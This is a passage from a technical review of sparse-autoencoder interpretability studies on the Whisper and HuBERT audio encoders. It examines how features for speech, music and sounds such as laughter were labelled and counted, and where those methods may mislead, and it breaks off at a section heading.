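A neuron's output never falls below about −0.17, which it reaches when the input is only mildly negative. A very negative input gives an output close to zero. Suppose a neuron's input rises from −3 to 3 during an "m" and then falls back to −3. At inputs of −3, −0.75, 3, −0.75 and −3, the outputs are −0.004, −0.170, 2.996, −0.170 and −0.004. The most negative outputs occur at the two edges of the "m", so anyone who plays the surrounding audio hears an "m".

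The negative values that Sadov saw on either side of the peaks were between −0.17 and −0.15, at the bottom of GELU's dip. This explanation doesn't cover neuron 1's isolated "s" sounds, and nobody seems to have tested it by measuring the neurons' values before GELU. If it is right, a noise neuron's most negative values would often mark where noise starts or stops, and a researcher looking for frames without noise would need values near zero.

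### Sadov's search for sounds

Sadov trained several autoencoders on the residual stream, and most of the features Sadov named were phonetic. A top-k dictionary for Whisper tiny gave five features for speech sounds and one for "mic or mouth noise". A dictionary for Whisper large-v3 gave features for speech sounds, silence and the start of speech, and one for noise at the start of a recording.

Gong and colleagues' finding that Whisper large retains background sound down to its last layer prompted Sadov to search for background sounds. Sadov trained a top-k autoencoder on the middle layer using a different training set, AudioSet, and then looked through ESC-50 for features that matched a kind of sound.

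The blog post doesn't specify the Whisper model. The notes to *FREUD* describe it as Whisper Large, and the configuration file names specify the first version of the large model and layer 16 of 32. One command in the notes points to a training file for Whisper tiny, but this is probably a copying mistake, because the command is identical to one in an earlier section about tiny. The feature numbers also fit the large model better. They run up to 17,967, which would require a dictionary about 47 times as wide as tiny's vectors but only about 14 times as wide as large's.

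Sadov listed eleven distinct features, two of which respond to silence before or after a sound. The table below lists the other nine. Sadov didn't group them, so the last two columns are an interpretation of the labels.

| Feature | Sadov's label | Kind of label | What the sounds may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5098 | Laughter | Single sound | One kind of event |
| 9077 | Keyboard clacking | Single sound | One kind of event |
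| 0 | Full-spectrum noise, particularly outdoors | Acoustic look-alikes | Energy at all frequencies |
| 9823 | Bird and insect calls | Acoustic look-alikes | High, repeated chirps |
| 5713 | Sirens, animal and infant cries | Acoustic look-alikes | A long wail with a sliding pitch |
| 2641 | Coughing, laughter, sneezing | Acoustic look-alikes | Short bursts of breath |
| 1750 | Animal bleating, human laughter, bird calls | Mixture | Perhaps a quick run of pitched pulses |
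| 10170 | Coughing and infant cries | Mixture | Nothing obvious, except that people make both |
| 17967 | Bells, buzzing, honking | Mixture | Perhaps a steady pitch with strong overtones |

### Sound shape or sound source?

Only two of the nine labels name a single kind of event. Feature 5713, the most interesting of the others, groups a siren with a crying baby and an animal. ESC-50 sorts its classes by source into animals, nature, people, the home and the city. These three sounds come from different groups, so a feature organised by source would be unlikely to combine them. But on a spectrogram all three can look like a stack of parallel lines that bend slowly up and down, so the feature seems to respond to wailing sounds regardless of their source.

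Some of the other labels are weaker evidence for this. Coughs, laughs and sneezes are all short bursts of breath, but they also all come from people, so feature 2641 fits a grouping by source equally well.

The labels also overlap. Laughter appears in three of them, and coughing and infant cries in two each. A top-k autoencoder can use many features on the same frame, so it might represent one laugh as a combination of features 5098, 2641 and 1750. If so, the mixed features describe components, such as a burst of breath or a run of pulses, that are useful because many different sounds contain them.

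Grouping sounds by shape would make sense given what Whisper is trained to do. Accurate transcription requires distinguishing a wail from a vowel, but it helps little to identify whether the wail came from a baby or an ambulance. That distinction doesn't help in predicting the no-speech token either.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) reports similar evidence from single neurons in a general-purpose audio model, which was trained on unlabelled recordings rather than on transcription. Some neurons responded to particular classes of sound, while others responded to several categories that were acoustically similar, for example in musical pitch. The neurons also affected how well the model classified sounds. The result supports the idea that audio networks in general sort sounds partly by acoustic similarity, but it is weak evidence about Whisper specifically because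 the two models were trained differently.

The mixed labels could also come from the autoencoder, because a dictionary with too few entries has to combine things that the encoder separates. A larger dictionary can split them, as Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) found for a speaker recognition model in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*. Their dictionary of 200 entries had one feature for Spanish speech, and their dictionary of 300 had separate features for Spanish-speaking men and women. Sadov trained only one dictionary on AudioSet sounds, so it is unclear whether feature 5713 would split into sirens and babies in a larger one.

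A synthetic tone that slides up and down like a siren would help to separate these explanations, because it has the shape of a wail but doesn't come from an animal, a baby or a vehicle. If feature 5713 responded to it as strongly as to real sirens, the case that the feature responds to shape would be much stronger. Sadov reported no such test.

### What the labels leave out

Sadov's catalogue gives no precision or recall for any feature. Precision is the share of a feature's active clips that contain the named sound, and recall is the share of clips with that sound in which the feature is active. Neither can be calculated from the top clips alone. Suppose the ten strongest clips for feature 5098 are all laughter. The feature could still be active in 300 ESC-50 clips, only 30 of them laughter. Since ESC-50 has 40 laughter clips, the feature's precision would be 10% and its recall 75%, and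 "laughter" would be a poor description of what it usually responds to.

Sadov's method, described in the notes to *FREUD*, is to upload a clip, note which features respond to it most strongly, and then check whether other clips that excite those features fit the pattern. This is efficient for finding a laughter feature, but it tends to find features for sounds the researcher already had in mind. The nine labels therefore don't show what share of the dictionary responds to non-speech sounds, or how many features have no recognisable meaning.

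For the sound experiment, Sadov first tried the older L1 autoencoders, which penalise the sum of the feature strengths, but those runs always collapsed into invalid numbers. Only the top-k runs converged. In Sadov's experience, L1 autoencoders otherwise tended to reconstruct the activations more accurately. The top-k dictionary for Whisper tiny had many dead features, which never respond to anything, even though its training included an extra loss meant to prevent them. Sadov didn't search thoroughly for good training settings and expected better ones to give cleaner features and fewer dead ones.

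In Whisper tiny, Sadov turned down a "th" feature and "th" disappeared from several parts of a transcript, which is evidence that the decoder depends on that feature. Sadov also reported no similar test for the sound features, such as those for laughter and sirens. Such a test would be harder to interpret, because a correct transcript wouldn't include sirens anyway, so removing the feature might not visibly change it.

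### Other dictionaries that name non-speech sounds

Pluth and colleagues provide the measurement missing from Sadov's catalogue, but for only one non-speech sound. They used TitaNet, a network that turns a few seconds of speech into 192 numbers describing the speaker's voice, and trained autoencoders on about 1.1 million of these vectors from customer service calls. They first tried to name features by listening to clips that shared an active feature, but this was much harder than they expected because most features matched nothing they could hear.

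To find a feature for music, they then labelled clips by hand as hold music or voice, trained a classifier on the dictionary features, and took the feature it weighted most heavily. In one dictionary of 200 entries, checking only whether feature 74 was active identified music with 92.3% precision and 99.1% recall.

The test set had 200 clips of each kind, so the feature's precision was higher than it would be in ordinary use. Judging by the figures, the feature was also active in roughly 16 of the 200 voice clips, or 8%. If only one clip in 20 were music, its precision would be about 40%, because false alarms from voice clips would outnumber correct detections. The task was also fairly easy, since hold music never overlapped with the caller's voice.

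Pluth and colleagues then turned the music feature off for music clips, and the rebuilt vectors moved from resembling typical music to resembling typical voice. Turning the feature on for voice clips had the opposite effect. The feature therefore carries much of the difference between music and voice in the autoencoder's copy of the vector, but TitaNet may not use that difference to recognise speakers.

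They also found no feature for English in any dictionary, although most of the calls were in English. They attribute this to the autoencoder representing English as the default and using a feature only to mark departures from it. The training audio therefore affects which features a dictionary contains, even for sounds common in that audio.

Aparin and colleagues labelled features in their Whisper and HuBERT dictionaries with an automatic captioning method, which gave labels such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". They have since released dictionaries for every encoder layer of Whisper large-v3, with a tool that ranks the top clips for any feature. Others could now repeat Sadov's search on a large Whisper model without training an autoencoder.

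A comparison across encoders makes the mixed labels look less like an accident of Sadov's method. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on seven frozen audio encoders and examined which features carried the evidence for each sound label. In CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions, about eight features on average carried most of the evidence. The speech encoders spread it over larger sets of more polysemantic features, so one would expect a speech encoder to have an overlapping set of features for laughter.

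Batra and colleagues also trained transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the next layer's activations instead of copying the current ones. A transcoder's prediction accuracy correlated only weakly (0.123) with whether its features each matched one class of sound, so the labels still need checking even when reconstruction loss is low.

More recent projects have built such checks into the labelling. *AR&D* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a language model that takes audio as input. It picks out the most and least representative clips for each feature and uses both sets to filter out features with mixed meanings before naming the rest. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) studies models that generate speech. It draws features at random, which avoids favouring sounds that the researcher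 had in mind. Gemini 3.5 Flash was then given five clips that activated a feature and five in which it was inactive, and asked to name the property that best separated the two sets.

Diwan and colleagues then tested whether the clips that excited a feature belonged together, whether the label predicted the feature's response to new audio, and whether the label stayed the same when they repeated the process with other clips. In the speech generator Qwen3-TTS, 684 features passed, some of which marked recording conditions rather than the voice. The same tests would suit Sadov's nine features well, especially the one on new audio, since a label such as "sirens, animal and infant cries" specifies which clips should excite the feature.

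## Counting speech, music and sound features layer by layer

In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues tried to measure how much of a dictionary responds to audio other than speech, which Sadov's nine sound labels don't show. They sorted the features in their dictionaries for the 12 encoder layers of Whisper small and HuBERT base, each with 6,144 features, by whether a feature was active mainly on speech, music or other sounds. Comparing the counts across layers could show where in the encoder speech and non-speech audio separate.

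### The audio behind the dictionaries

About 50 features are active per frame, so the average feature is active on 0.8% of frames. Aparin and colleagues drew the 2,800 hours of training audio from a pool of more than 55,000 hours, most of which is speech from the LibriHeavy collection. The sampling weights therefore mattered more than the sizes of the collections. The team gave high weights to several small collections of noises and sound events to push the dictionaries towards non-speech audio. Even so, the average batch was about 45% music.

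| Domain | Share of training frames | Collections in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | about 40% | LibriSpeech (test recordings), IEMOCAP, ESD, Expresso, MELD, DEMAND |
| Music | about 45% | MTG-Jamendo |
| Other sounds | about 15% | WHAM!, FSD50K, VocalSound, Nonspeech7k, ESC-50, VGGSound |

The domains aren't cleanly separated. FSD50K and VGGSound both include clips of musical instruments, and many songs contain singing. Aparin and colleagues also listed DEMAND under sounds when describing the training mix but under speech in the count. The 15% of training frames from other sounds includes MUSAN, which contains speech and music as well as noise.

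They compared dictionaries 8 and 32 times as wide as the model's vectors and kept the smaller one because both reconstructed the activations about equally well. Some features were dead, but the number of live ones was always at least twice the width of the model's vectors. For Whisper small, that means at least 1,536 of the 6,144 features were live. Any percentage of "all features" therefore depends on whether the total includes the dead ones.

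### How many features return in a second training run

An autoencoder's weights start out random, so training it with a different seed can produce a different dictionary of features. If most features changed from run to run, a count of music features could reflect one training run rather than the speech encoder.

Aparin and colleagues tested this by asking whether a feature in one dictionary had a counterpart in another that was active on roughly the same frames:

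overlap = frames where both are active / frames where at least one is active

Two features counted as a match if their overlap was above 0.5. For example, two features that share 300 of their combined 500 frames have an overlap of 0.6. Aparin and colleagues state in their abstract that over 50% of features remain consistent across random seeds. The table shows the evidence, converted from counts to percentages of the 6,144 features. The "second seed" columns compare two separately trained dictionaries, and the "halfway" columns compare a finished dictionary with the same run after 100,000 of its 200,000 steps.

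| Layer | HuBERT, second seed, LibriSpeech | HuBERT, second seed, FSD50K | HuBERT, second seed, music | HuBERT, halfway, LibriSpeech | Whisper, halfway, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% | 25% | 21% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 41% | 32% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% | 59% | 26% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% | 82% | 61% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% | 71% | 76% |

The abstract's claim holds for HuBERT's layers 10 and 12 on speech and for its layer 10 on music. It fails in the other 12 second-seed comparisons, including every one on FSD50K's sound clips. Some of that shortfall may come from inactive features rather than instability. A feature that is never active on the test clips can't match anything, and a feature for the vowel in "see" is unlikely to be active on a recording of rain.

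Aparin and colleagues gave no second-seed result for Whisper. The halfway comparison is an easier test because both dictionaries started from the same initial values. In HuBERT, the halfway version matched more features than the second seed did in all 15 combinations of layer and audio. In Whisper, only 26% of features matched in the halfway comparison at layer 7, where the count of speech features changes most. If Whisper behaves like HuBERT, even fewer would match with a new seed.

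Low agreement between seeds also occurs in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries that use the top-k rule depended more on the seed than those that penalise the sum of feature strengths. HuBERT's later layers look fairly good by comparison, though a dictionary with 6,144 entries may be easier to reproduce than one with 131,000.

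A missing feature doesn't necessarily mean that the run missed something in the encoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that change between seeds still reflect the same low-dimensional regions of activation space, which each run divides differently. Stable features carried most of the signal needed to reconstruct activations and to make the model's predictions. If audio features also vary in this way, a second run might cover the same "music" region with different features, and perhaps a different number of them. Aparin and colleagues had the second HuBERT dictionaries needed to check how much the number changes, but reported no second count.

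Features almost never matched between the two models. On LibriSpeech, at most 180 features (3%) in any of the five tested layers had a counterpart in the other model's dictionary. On music, the number of matches fell from 44 at layer 1 to 6 at layer 12. Aparin and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the models' different training data and objectives. Seed differences must also contribute in the early layers, where HuBERT dictionaries trained with different seeds hardly match each other.

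### The rule that assigns a feature to a domain

The count depends on each feature's activation frequency, which Aparin and colleagues measured in two ways. At frame level, it is the share of a domain's frames on which the feature is active. At clip level, it is the share of a domain's clips in which the feature is active at least once. A feature belongs to domain D if its frequency there beats its frequency in each competing domain E by at least a threshold τ:

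f(D) − f(E) ≥ τ

The thresholds were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04 at frame level and 0.5 and 0.3 at clip level. Passing a higher threshold meant a more confident assignment, and features that passed none remained unassigned.

Take an invented feature that responds to long, steady pitches:

| | Speech | Other sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |
| Share of clips | 10% | 45% | 80% |

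At frame level, music leads the other sounds by 5 percentage points. This exceeds the 0.04 threshold, so the feature counts as a music feature. At clip level, music leads by 35 points, which exceeds the 0.3 threshold.

Aparin and colleagues also applied the rule to each pair of domains, ignoring the third. The example feature's clip-level frequency is 35 points higher for other sounds than for speech, so it also counts as a sound feature. At frame level the difference is only 2.5 points, so the feature gets no second label. A feature can meet the rule for at most one domain when all three are compared, so any overlap between the music set and the sound set must come from the pairwise comparisons.

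### What the count found

In Whisper, 20% to 28% of features were music features at clip level, with a peak around layer 5. That would be 1,200 to 1,700 features if the percentages refer to the whole dictionary, but Aparin and colleagues describe them as a share of the "detected audio-level activations", so it is unclear what total they used. Speech features peaked at about 13% in the middle layers, then dropped sharply between layers 6 and 7, to a few percent.

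At the frame level, the share of speech features instead rose from about 2% at layer 6 (roughly 120 features) to about 3.5% at layer 7 (roughly 215). Aparin and colleagues suggest that some layers encode speech more locally, in individual frames, even as fewer features mark a whole clip as speech.

The fall at clip level may not mean that the encoder loses anything, because a feature counts as active in a clip even if it is active on only one frame. Suppose a feature for a speech sound is active on 6% of speech frames and 0.3% of frames in other sounds. It is active 20 times as often on speech, and the gap of 5.7 points makes it a speech feature at frame level. A ten-second clip has 500 frames, so if the active frames were scattered at random, the feature would be active in nearly every speech clip but also in 78% of the sound clips. That gap is only 22 points, which is too small to give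 the feature a domain at clip level. The clip-level count would fall in this way if the features at layer 7 respond to individual speech sounds and occasionally activate on noises that resemble them.

Whisper's music features were also strong, with average strengths clustered at about 3 to 6 in layers 6 and 7, while its speech and sound features lay between about 0.5 and 2. Aparin and colleagues conclude that Whisper has a dedicated set of features for music. In HuBERT, features for all three domains had similar strengths, about 0.4 to 1.0, with no separate cluster. HuBERT had more speech features than Whisper at clip level and fewer at frame level.

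The difference in strength is harder to dismiss than the difference in counts, because it doesn't depend directly on how many features pass a threshold. Clip length could still affect it, since the team generally used a feature's maximum over the clip for clip-level analysis, and longer clips tend to have higher maxima. But length alone seems unlikely to produce a threefold difference, particularly one that appears in Whisper and not in HuBERT.

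### Music absorbs the other sounds

At most layers of HuBERT and Whisper, the set of speech features was separate from the music and sound sets. Almost all sound features were also music features, at both clip level and frame level. Aparin and colleagues excluded features with more than one label from their layer-by-layer percentages, which left almost no sound features in HuBERT and a few in Whisper, mainly at frame level. They say this is because many sound features are active more often on music than on the sound collections.

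Comparing the categories in pairs makes a large overlap between the music and sound sets likely. Suppose a feature is active in 60% of music clips, 60% of sound clips and 5% of speech clips. It is more common in both music and sound clips than in speech clips, so it receives both labels, even though it only separates speech from non-speech. Such features could account for much of the apparent absorption, and shared material such as guitars in FSD50K could add to it.

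The rule also excludes features for specific sounds. A feature's lead over another domain can't be greater than its own frequency, so it must be active in at least 30% of a domain's clips or 4% of its frames to get a label. ESC-50 has 50 classes of equal size, so a feature active in every dog-bark clip and no others would be active in only 2% of the clips and would get no label. The same limit applies to the laughter and sneezing features that Aparin and colleagues found by searching with labels, since most clips in the sound collections contain neither sound.

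This count favors music because songs resemble each other more than environmental sounds do. Most songs have sustained notes, a beat and several instruments at once, so a feature for any of these can be active in a third of all songs. Traffic, sneezes and crickets have much less in common. The near absence of sound features therefore shows that few features are shared by most environmental sounds and missing from music. The encoder may still have many features for particular sounds.

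Some separate evidence suggests that such specific features are scarce in Whisper. Using transcoders, Batra and colleagues found "zero class-monosemantic routing" in the encoder they call Whisper-S, which means roughly that none of the features connecting its layers matched only one class of sound. Transcoders are a different kind of dictionary, so this result supports the low count of sound features but doesn't confirm it.

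The overlap between the speech set and the music set is more informative. A feature for sung and spoken vowels would be more common in both speech and songs than in other sounds, such as rain or traffic, so it would be in both sets. At most layers, few features were in both. The broad features in both encoders mostly separate speech from everything else, although a music collection with little singing would produce the same pattern. Whisper's no-speech token encourages this separation in training, but HuBERT shows it too without such a token. Acoustic differences, such as the pauses and rapid changes in speech, probably account for much of it.

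### How clip length can create a music feature

The clip-level measure favours whichever domain has the longest clips. If a feature is active on a share *q* of frames, scattered at random, the chance that it appears at least once in a clip of *n* frames is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

For a feature active on 0.2% of frames in every domain, the result depends only on the length of the clip:

| Clip length | Frames | Chance that the feature appears |
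|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 150 | 26% |
| 5 seconds | 250 | 39% |
| 10 seconds | 500 | 63% |
| 30 seconds | 1,500 | 95% |

This feature is not selective for any domain. But if the music came in 30-second clips and the speech and other sounds in five-second clips, it would score 56 points higher on music than on the other two and pass even the strictest threshold.

Real features are usually active for several frames in a row, which weakens the effect. If the same feature were active in runs of ten frames, it would appear in about 5% of five-second clips and 26% of 30-second clips, and the 21-point gap would be too small for a label. But a feature active on 2% of frames in runs of ten would have the original gap, so the problem would affect more common features instead.

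Aparin and colleagues don't state which clip lengths they used for the count, but their stability test gives a hint. It used 500 clips from each of three collections, and the reported frame totals work out at about 30 seconds per clip for LibriSpeech, 3 seconds for FSD50K and 3.4 seconds for MTG-Jamendo. Most LibriSpeech recordings are much shorter than 30 seconds, so the team may have padded them or listed the totals in a different order from the names.

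If the count used the same lengths, the bias favoured speech over music, so music's lead at clip level would be real and possibly larger than it looks. But the count also drew on ten other collections, and MTG-Jamendo consists of whole songs, which have to be cut to a chosen length. Cutting them to fill Whisper's 30-second window would be a natural choice and would shift the bias towards music. Without the lengths, the clip-level comparison between domains is hard to interpret.

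Comparisons between layers are safer, assuming that the same clips went through every layer. But features may activate in longer or shorter runs at different depths, so the effect of clip length may also change. Frame-level frequencies don't have this problem, but they depend on padding, because silent frames lower a domain's average. Aparin and colleagues' released code includes the functions for collecting activation frequencies and labelling features by domain, so anyone with the audio could cut every clip to the same length and repeat the count.

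### The training mix and the single music collection

A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training places them where they reduce the total error most. Music makes up 45% of the frames and other sounds 15%, so an entry for a common musical pattern can reduce the error on far more frames than an entry for a common kind of noise. We would therefore expect more music features than sound features even if Whisper itself gave both equal space. Pluth and colleagues saw a stronger version of this effect when their dictionaries, trained mostly on English calls, had no feature for English.

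Aparin and colleagues used the same training mix for every layer and both models, so the mix doesn't explain why Whisper's music features peak near layer 5 or why they are so much stronger than HuBERT's. It does undermine direct comparisons between domains, such as the claim that Whisper has about twice as many music features as speech features. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of speech features may reflect stronger compression of speech or a more efficient representation of it. A simpler explanation is that music made up 45% of the training mix. They could have tested this by training a second dictionary on equal parts of each domain.

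Whisper's early layers also contain many near-copies, which complicates the counts. Aparin and colleagues counted features that matched another feature in their own dictionary, again with an overlap of more than 0.5. On music, they found 1,328 at layer 4 of Whisper, or 22% of the dictionary, against 30 in HuBERT. Whisper's number fell to 736 at layer 7 and 101 at layer 10. They didn't report it for layer 5, where the music features peak, but it was presumably high there too. Part of the peak may therefore be several features marking nearly the same stretches of music. For instance, if a drum beat activated four features on mostly the same frames, the count would include all four.

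All of the music came from one collection, MTG-Jamendo. The six speech collections differ in microphones, rooms and speaking styles, so a feature common to most of them is likely to respond to speech. A feature common to MTG-Jamendo's songs might respond to music, but it might also respond to studio mastering, steady high volume or traces of audio compression. A second music collection with different recording conditions, such as field recordings or live concerts, would help distinguish these possibilities.

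### What an untrained encoder would show

Feature counts, like probe results, need to be compared with those from an untrained network. A network with random weights still preserves some of the spectrogram differences between music and speech, so a dictionary trained on its activations would probably contain features that are active more often on music. The number of music features in Whisper is evidence about what Whisper learned only if it exceeds the number found in an untrained network. Aparin and colleagues reported no such comparison.

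Work on text shows that this control can matter. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of autoencoders had similar reconstruction quality and similar scores for how well an automatic pipeline could explain their features. Heap and colleagues recommend randomised baselines as a routine check.

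Features from random networks tend to be simple. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a small amount of similarity between dictionaries from the small model Pythia-70m and a randomised copy. The paper links this similarity to features that respond to a single token rather than a broader idea. The audio counterpart of a single token would be a simple acoustic pattern, such as a steady pitch or a loud, unbroken stretch of sound. Both are more common in songs than in speech. A random encoder might therefore reproduce the clip-level music count, but it would be less likely to produce a laughter feature.

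A sparse autoencoder still needs a control even when it reconstructs activations well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features were known. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of those features. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct Whisper's activations well and still split them into different features from the ones Whisper uses.

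Kawamura and colleagues used a different method for the same kind of count, applying it to single neurons in M2D, which learned from unlabelled recordings. For each neuron, they found the share of each class's clips on which it was active, divided these shares by their sum, and computed the entropy of the result. Entropy is low when one or a few classes account for most of the total. A neuron that is active on 10% of barking clips and no other clips therefore gets the lowest possible entropy, whereas the threshold rule in AudioSAE would leave it unassigned.

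The method kept the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 2% of them for ESC-50, and then those most often active on a given class. On ESC-50, it found an average of 38 class-specific neurons, and 98% of the classes had at least one. Since the method always keeps a fixed percentage of neurons, it would find "specific" ones in any network, including a random one. A comparison with a network of the same design trained on AudioSet's labels is more useful. That network had an average of 25 specific neurons on ESC-50, and the share of classes with at least one was lower on several other collections, at 49% on one set of speakers.

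Kawamura and colleagues' comparison shows that the kind of training changes the count, at least for neurons. The nearest equivalent in AudioSAE compares Whisper with HuBERT, but those two models differ in both training audio and objective. A copy of Whisper small with random weights would be a cleaner comparison, because it would share Whisper's design and could use the same audio, dictionary size and thresholds. If music features also made up 20% or more of its dictionaries, the size of Whisper's music set would be weak evidence of what Whisper learned from its captions.

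## Searching for single features for laughter, sighs and breathing

The domain count leaves out features for rare sounds such as laughter, but Aparin and colleagues also searched by label. For each label, such as laughter or sneezing, they looked for a single dictionary feature whose strength separates samples with that label from all others. Sadov had named features for laughter, coughing and animal calls by ear, without measuring how often they responded to anything else. The label search measures this, but its threshold for success is lenient.

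### How a feature passes

The test audio is a reference set of 1,000 samples from two sound collections (FSD50K and ESC-50) and three speech collections (LibriTTS, Expresso and ESD). For one label and one layer's dictionary, the search has three steps:

1. Take every feature that is active on samples with the label.
2. Move a threshold from the feature's lowest value to its highest in steps of 0.1. At each threshold, count a sample as detected if the feature exceeds the threshold.
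3. Compute the F1 score at each threshold, and keep the feature if any of these scores is above 0.5.

One can compute F1 directly from counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose that 40 of the samples contain laughter, the number of clips *ESC-50* has per class. A feature that detects 20 of them and also responds to 20 other samples has 20 hits, 20 false alarms and 20 misses, so its F1 is 40/80 = 0.5. It narrowly fails, because the score has to exceed 0.5. With 19 false alarms it would score 0.506 and pass.

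Very different features can pass the same test:

| Laughter samples detected, of 40 | Most false alarms allowed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 93% | 35% |
| 20 | 19 | 51% | 50% |
| 30 | 49 | 38% | 75% |
| 40 | 79 | 34% | 100% |

A feature in the top row responds almost only to laughter but misses most of it, so it may detect only one kind of laugh. A feature in the bottom row responds to every laugh, but two-thirds of its detections are not laughter.

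### Where the features turned up

Aparin and colleagues found laughter features in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper small. Features for sighs and sneezes appeared in both models, between layers 1 and 7. They found features for whispered speech in layers 1 to 5 of HuBERT but report none for Whisper. The best of these, feature 6106 in layer 4, had an F1 of 0.6. If its precision and recall were equal, it found 60% of the whispered samples, and 40% of its detections were wrong.

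Most of these layers are in the first half of the encoder, which makes sense for sounds that stand out in the spectrogram. For example, a whisper lacks the evenly spaced lines of voiced speech because the vocal folds don't vibrate, and a layer close to the input could detect this. HuBERT has no laughter feature after layer 6, while Whisper has one at layer 9. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that sound classification gets worse with depth in HuBERT but not in Whisper, although one feature in one layer is weak evidence.

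The gaps in Whisper are odd because each layer adds to the residual stream, so information about laughter is unlikely to vanish after layer 1 and return at layer 6. The threshold may explain the gaps, since a feature that scores 0.49 counts as missing and one that scores 0.51 counts as found. The training run may also matter, because each layer has its own dictionary. When Aparin's team trained a second HuBERT dictionary with a different seed, only about 7% of the layer 1 features reappeared. Another run could therefore change which layers have a laughter feature.

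### Picking the best of 73,728 features

Each model has 12 dictionaries of 6,144 features, or 73,728 features in all, some of them dead. The search tries each feature at thresholds 0.1 apart, so a feature that peaks at 1 gets about ten thresholds and one that peaks at 6 gets about sixty. It keeps the best score across all features and thresholds on the same 1,000 samples, and the maximum of many noisy scores is usually too high.

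How much this matters depends on how many samples carry the label, which Aparin and colleagues don't state. Suppose only four of the 1,000 samples are sneezes. A feature passes if two of its three strongest samples are sneezes, because a threshold just below the third gives an F1 of 4/7, or 0.57. A feature unrelated to sneezing has about a 3.6 in 100,000 chance of this, so over 73,728 features we should expect two or three to pass by luck. With 40 sneezes, an unrelated feature would essentially never pass. At least a third of its detections would have to be correct, as they are for the features in the table above, but only about 4% would be correct by chance.

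Features whose true score is just below the threshold are a bigger worry for common labels. For example, a feature might detect 45% of all laughter and score 0.45 on a very large collection. On 40 laughter samples, it would detect 18 on average, give or take about three depending on the sample. If it detects 21, with 22 false alarms, it scores 0.506 and passes. A dictionary with several such features would probably yield at least one "laughter feature" that fails on new audio.

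The usual remedy is to choose the feature and threshold on half of the samples and report the score on the other half. Aparin's team reported no such split. They did plot the strength of several features above the spectrograms of example clips, so a reader can check that a feature rises at the laugh and not elsewhere in the recording. These plots are useful evidence about timing, but the team selected the examples.

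### Labels written by a captioning model

A label search can find only sounds that somebody labelled. To name other features, Aparin and colleagues automated the listening that Sadov did manually. For each feature, they took the frames where its value exceeded 0.1, joined them end to end and cut the result into two-second pieces. An audio captioning model described each piece in a sentence. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, then condensed the captions into one label.

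This produced labels that the datasets' annotations lacked, including "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing". All four sounds last or repeat and have a clear pitch, so they should remain recognisable after the cutting and joining.

Briefer events may not be captioned reliably. A frame lasts 20 milliseconds, so if a feature is active for one frame at a time, a two-second piece contains 100 fragments from different moments, joined together. Even a well-trained captioner would struggle to describe that, and the joins could add a buzz. A label like "high-pitched beeping" would need checking against the original clips.

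For both models, the most common label was speech, partly because the captioner was trained mainly on music and sounds and has little vocabulary for phonetics. A feature that responded to the syllable "ba" was captioned "a man is speaking". For a feature that responds to one vowel, the captioner receives a series of different people making the same sound, and it may describe this as a conversation.

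The low threshold also favours speech, because the reference audio is mostly speech. For example, an alarm feature might be strongly active on 500 frames of alarms and also rise just above 0.1 on 1% of the frames in 700 five-second speech samples, which adds 1,750 frames. Speech would then make up 78% of the audio the captioner receives, and the alarm feature would get a speech label. Aparin's team acknowledges this bias and says it chose the value of 0.1 by trial. A threshold of, say, half of each feature's maximum would remove most of these weak responses.

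So the frequency of the speech label is poor evidence that most features in Whisper or HuBERT respond to speech. The less common labels are more informative, since the bias works against them. Even so, the team didn't test whether a label predicted the feature's response to new audio, a test Diwan and colleagues ran for speech generators.

### Why breathing and animal sounds may be missing

The label search found no reliable feature for breathing or animal sounds. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models spread information about these sounds across many features, so no single feature carries enough of it. This is plausible, but the design of the search could explain the result more simply.

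"Animal sounds" is a much broader label than "laughter". ESC-50 alone has ten animal classes. If the search used one label for all ten, a perfect dog feature would detect 40 of 400 animal clips with no false alarms, and its F1 would be only 0.18. Even with no false alarms, a feature would have to cover at least four of the ten animals to pass, so the encoder could have a separate excellent feature for each animal and still fail. The captioning method did find a feature for birdsong.

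Breathing has the opposite problem, because it occurs in many samples that don't carry the label. People breathe between phrases, and the reference set contains a lot of speech. Suppose a feature responds to all 40 breathing clips and also to 300 speech samples with an audible breath. Every detection is correct, but the search counts the 300 speech samples as false alarms and gives the feature an F1 of 0.21. A higher threshold would help only if the labelled breaths are louder or longer than the unlabelled ones.

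If breathing is coded across many features, a classifier using all 6,144 should detect it well even though no single feature does. Aparin's team ran this kind of test for speakers' gender, accent and emotion, but not for breathing. Most of the information was in 10 to 150 features for two-way distinctions such as gender, and in 500 to 3,000 for five-way ones. The closest evidence for breathing comes from Gong and colleagues, whose linear classifier on the last layer of Whisper large averaged 87% over the 50 ESC-50 classes. Breathing is one of those classes, but the classifier could still have done badly on it.

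### The "19–27% of features" figure comes from vowels

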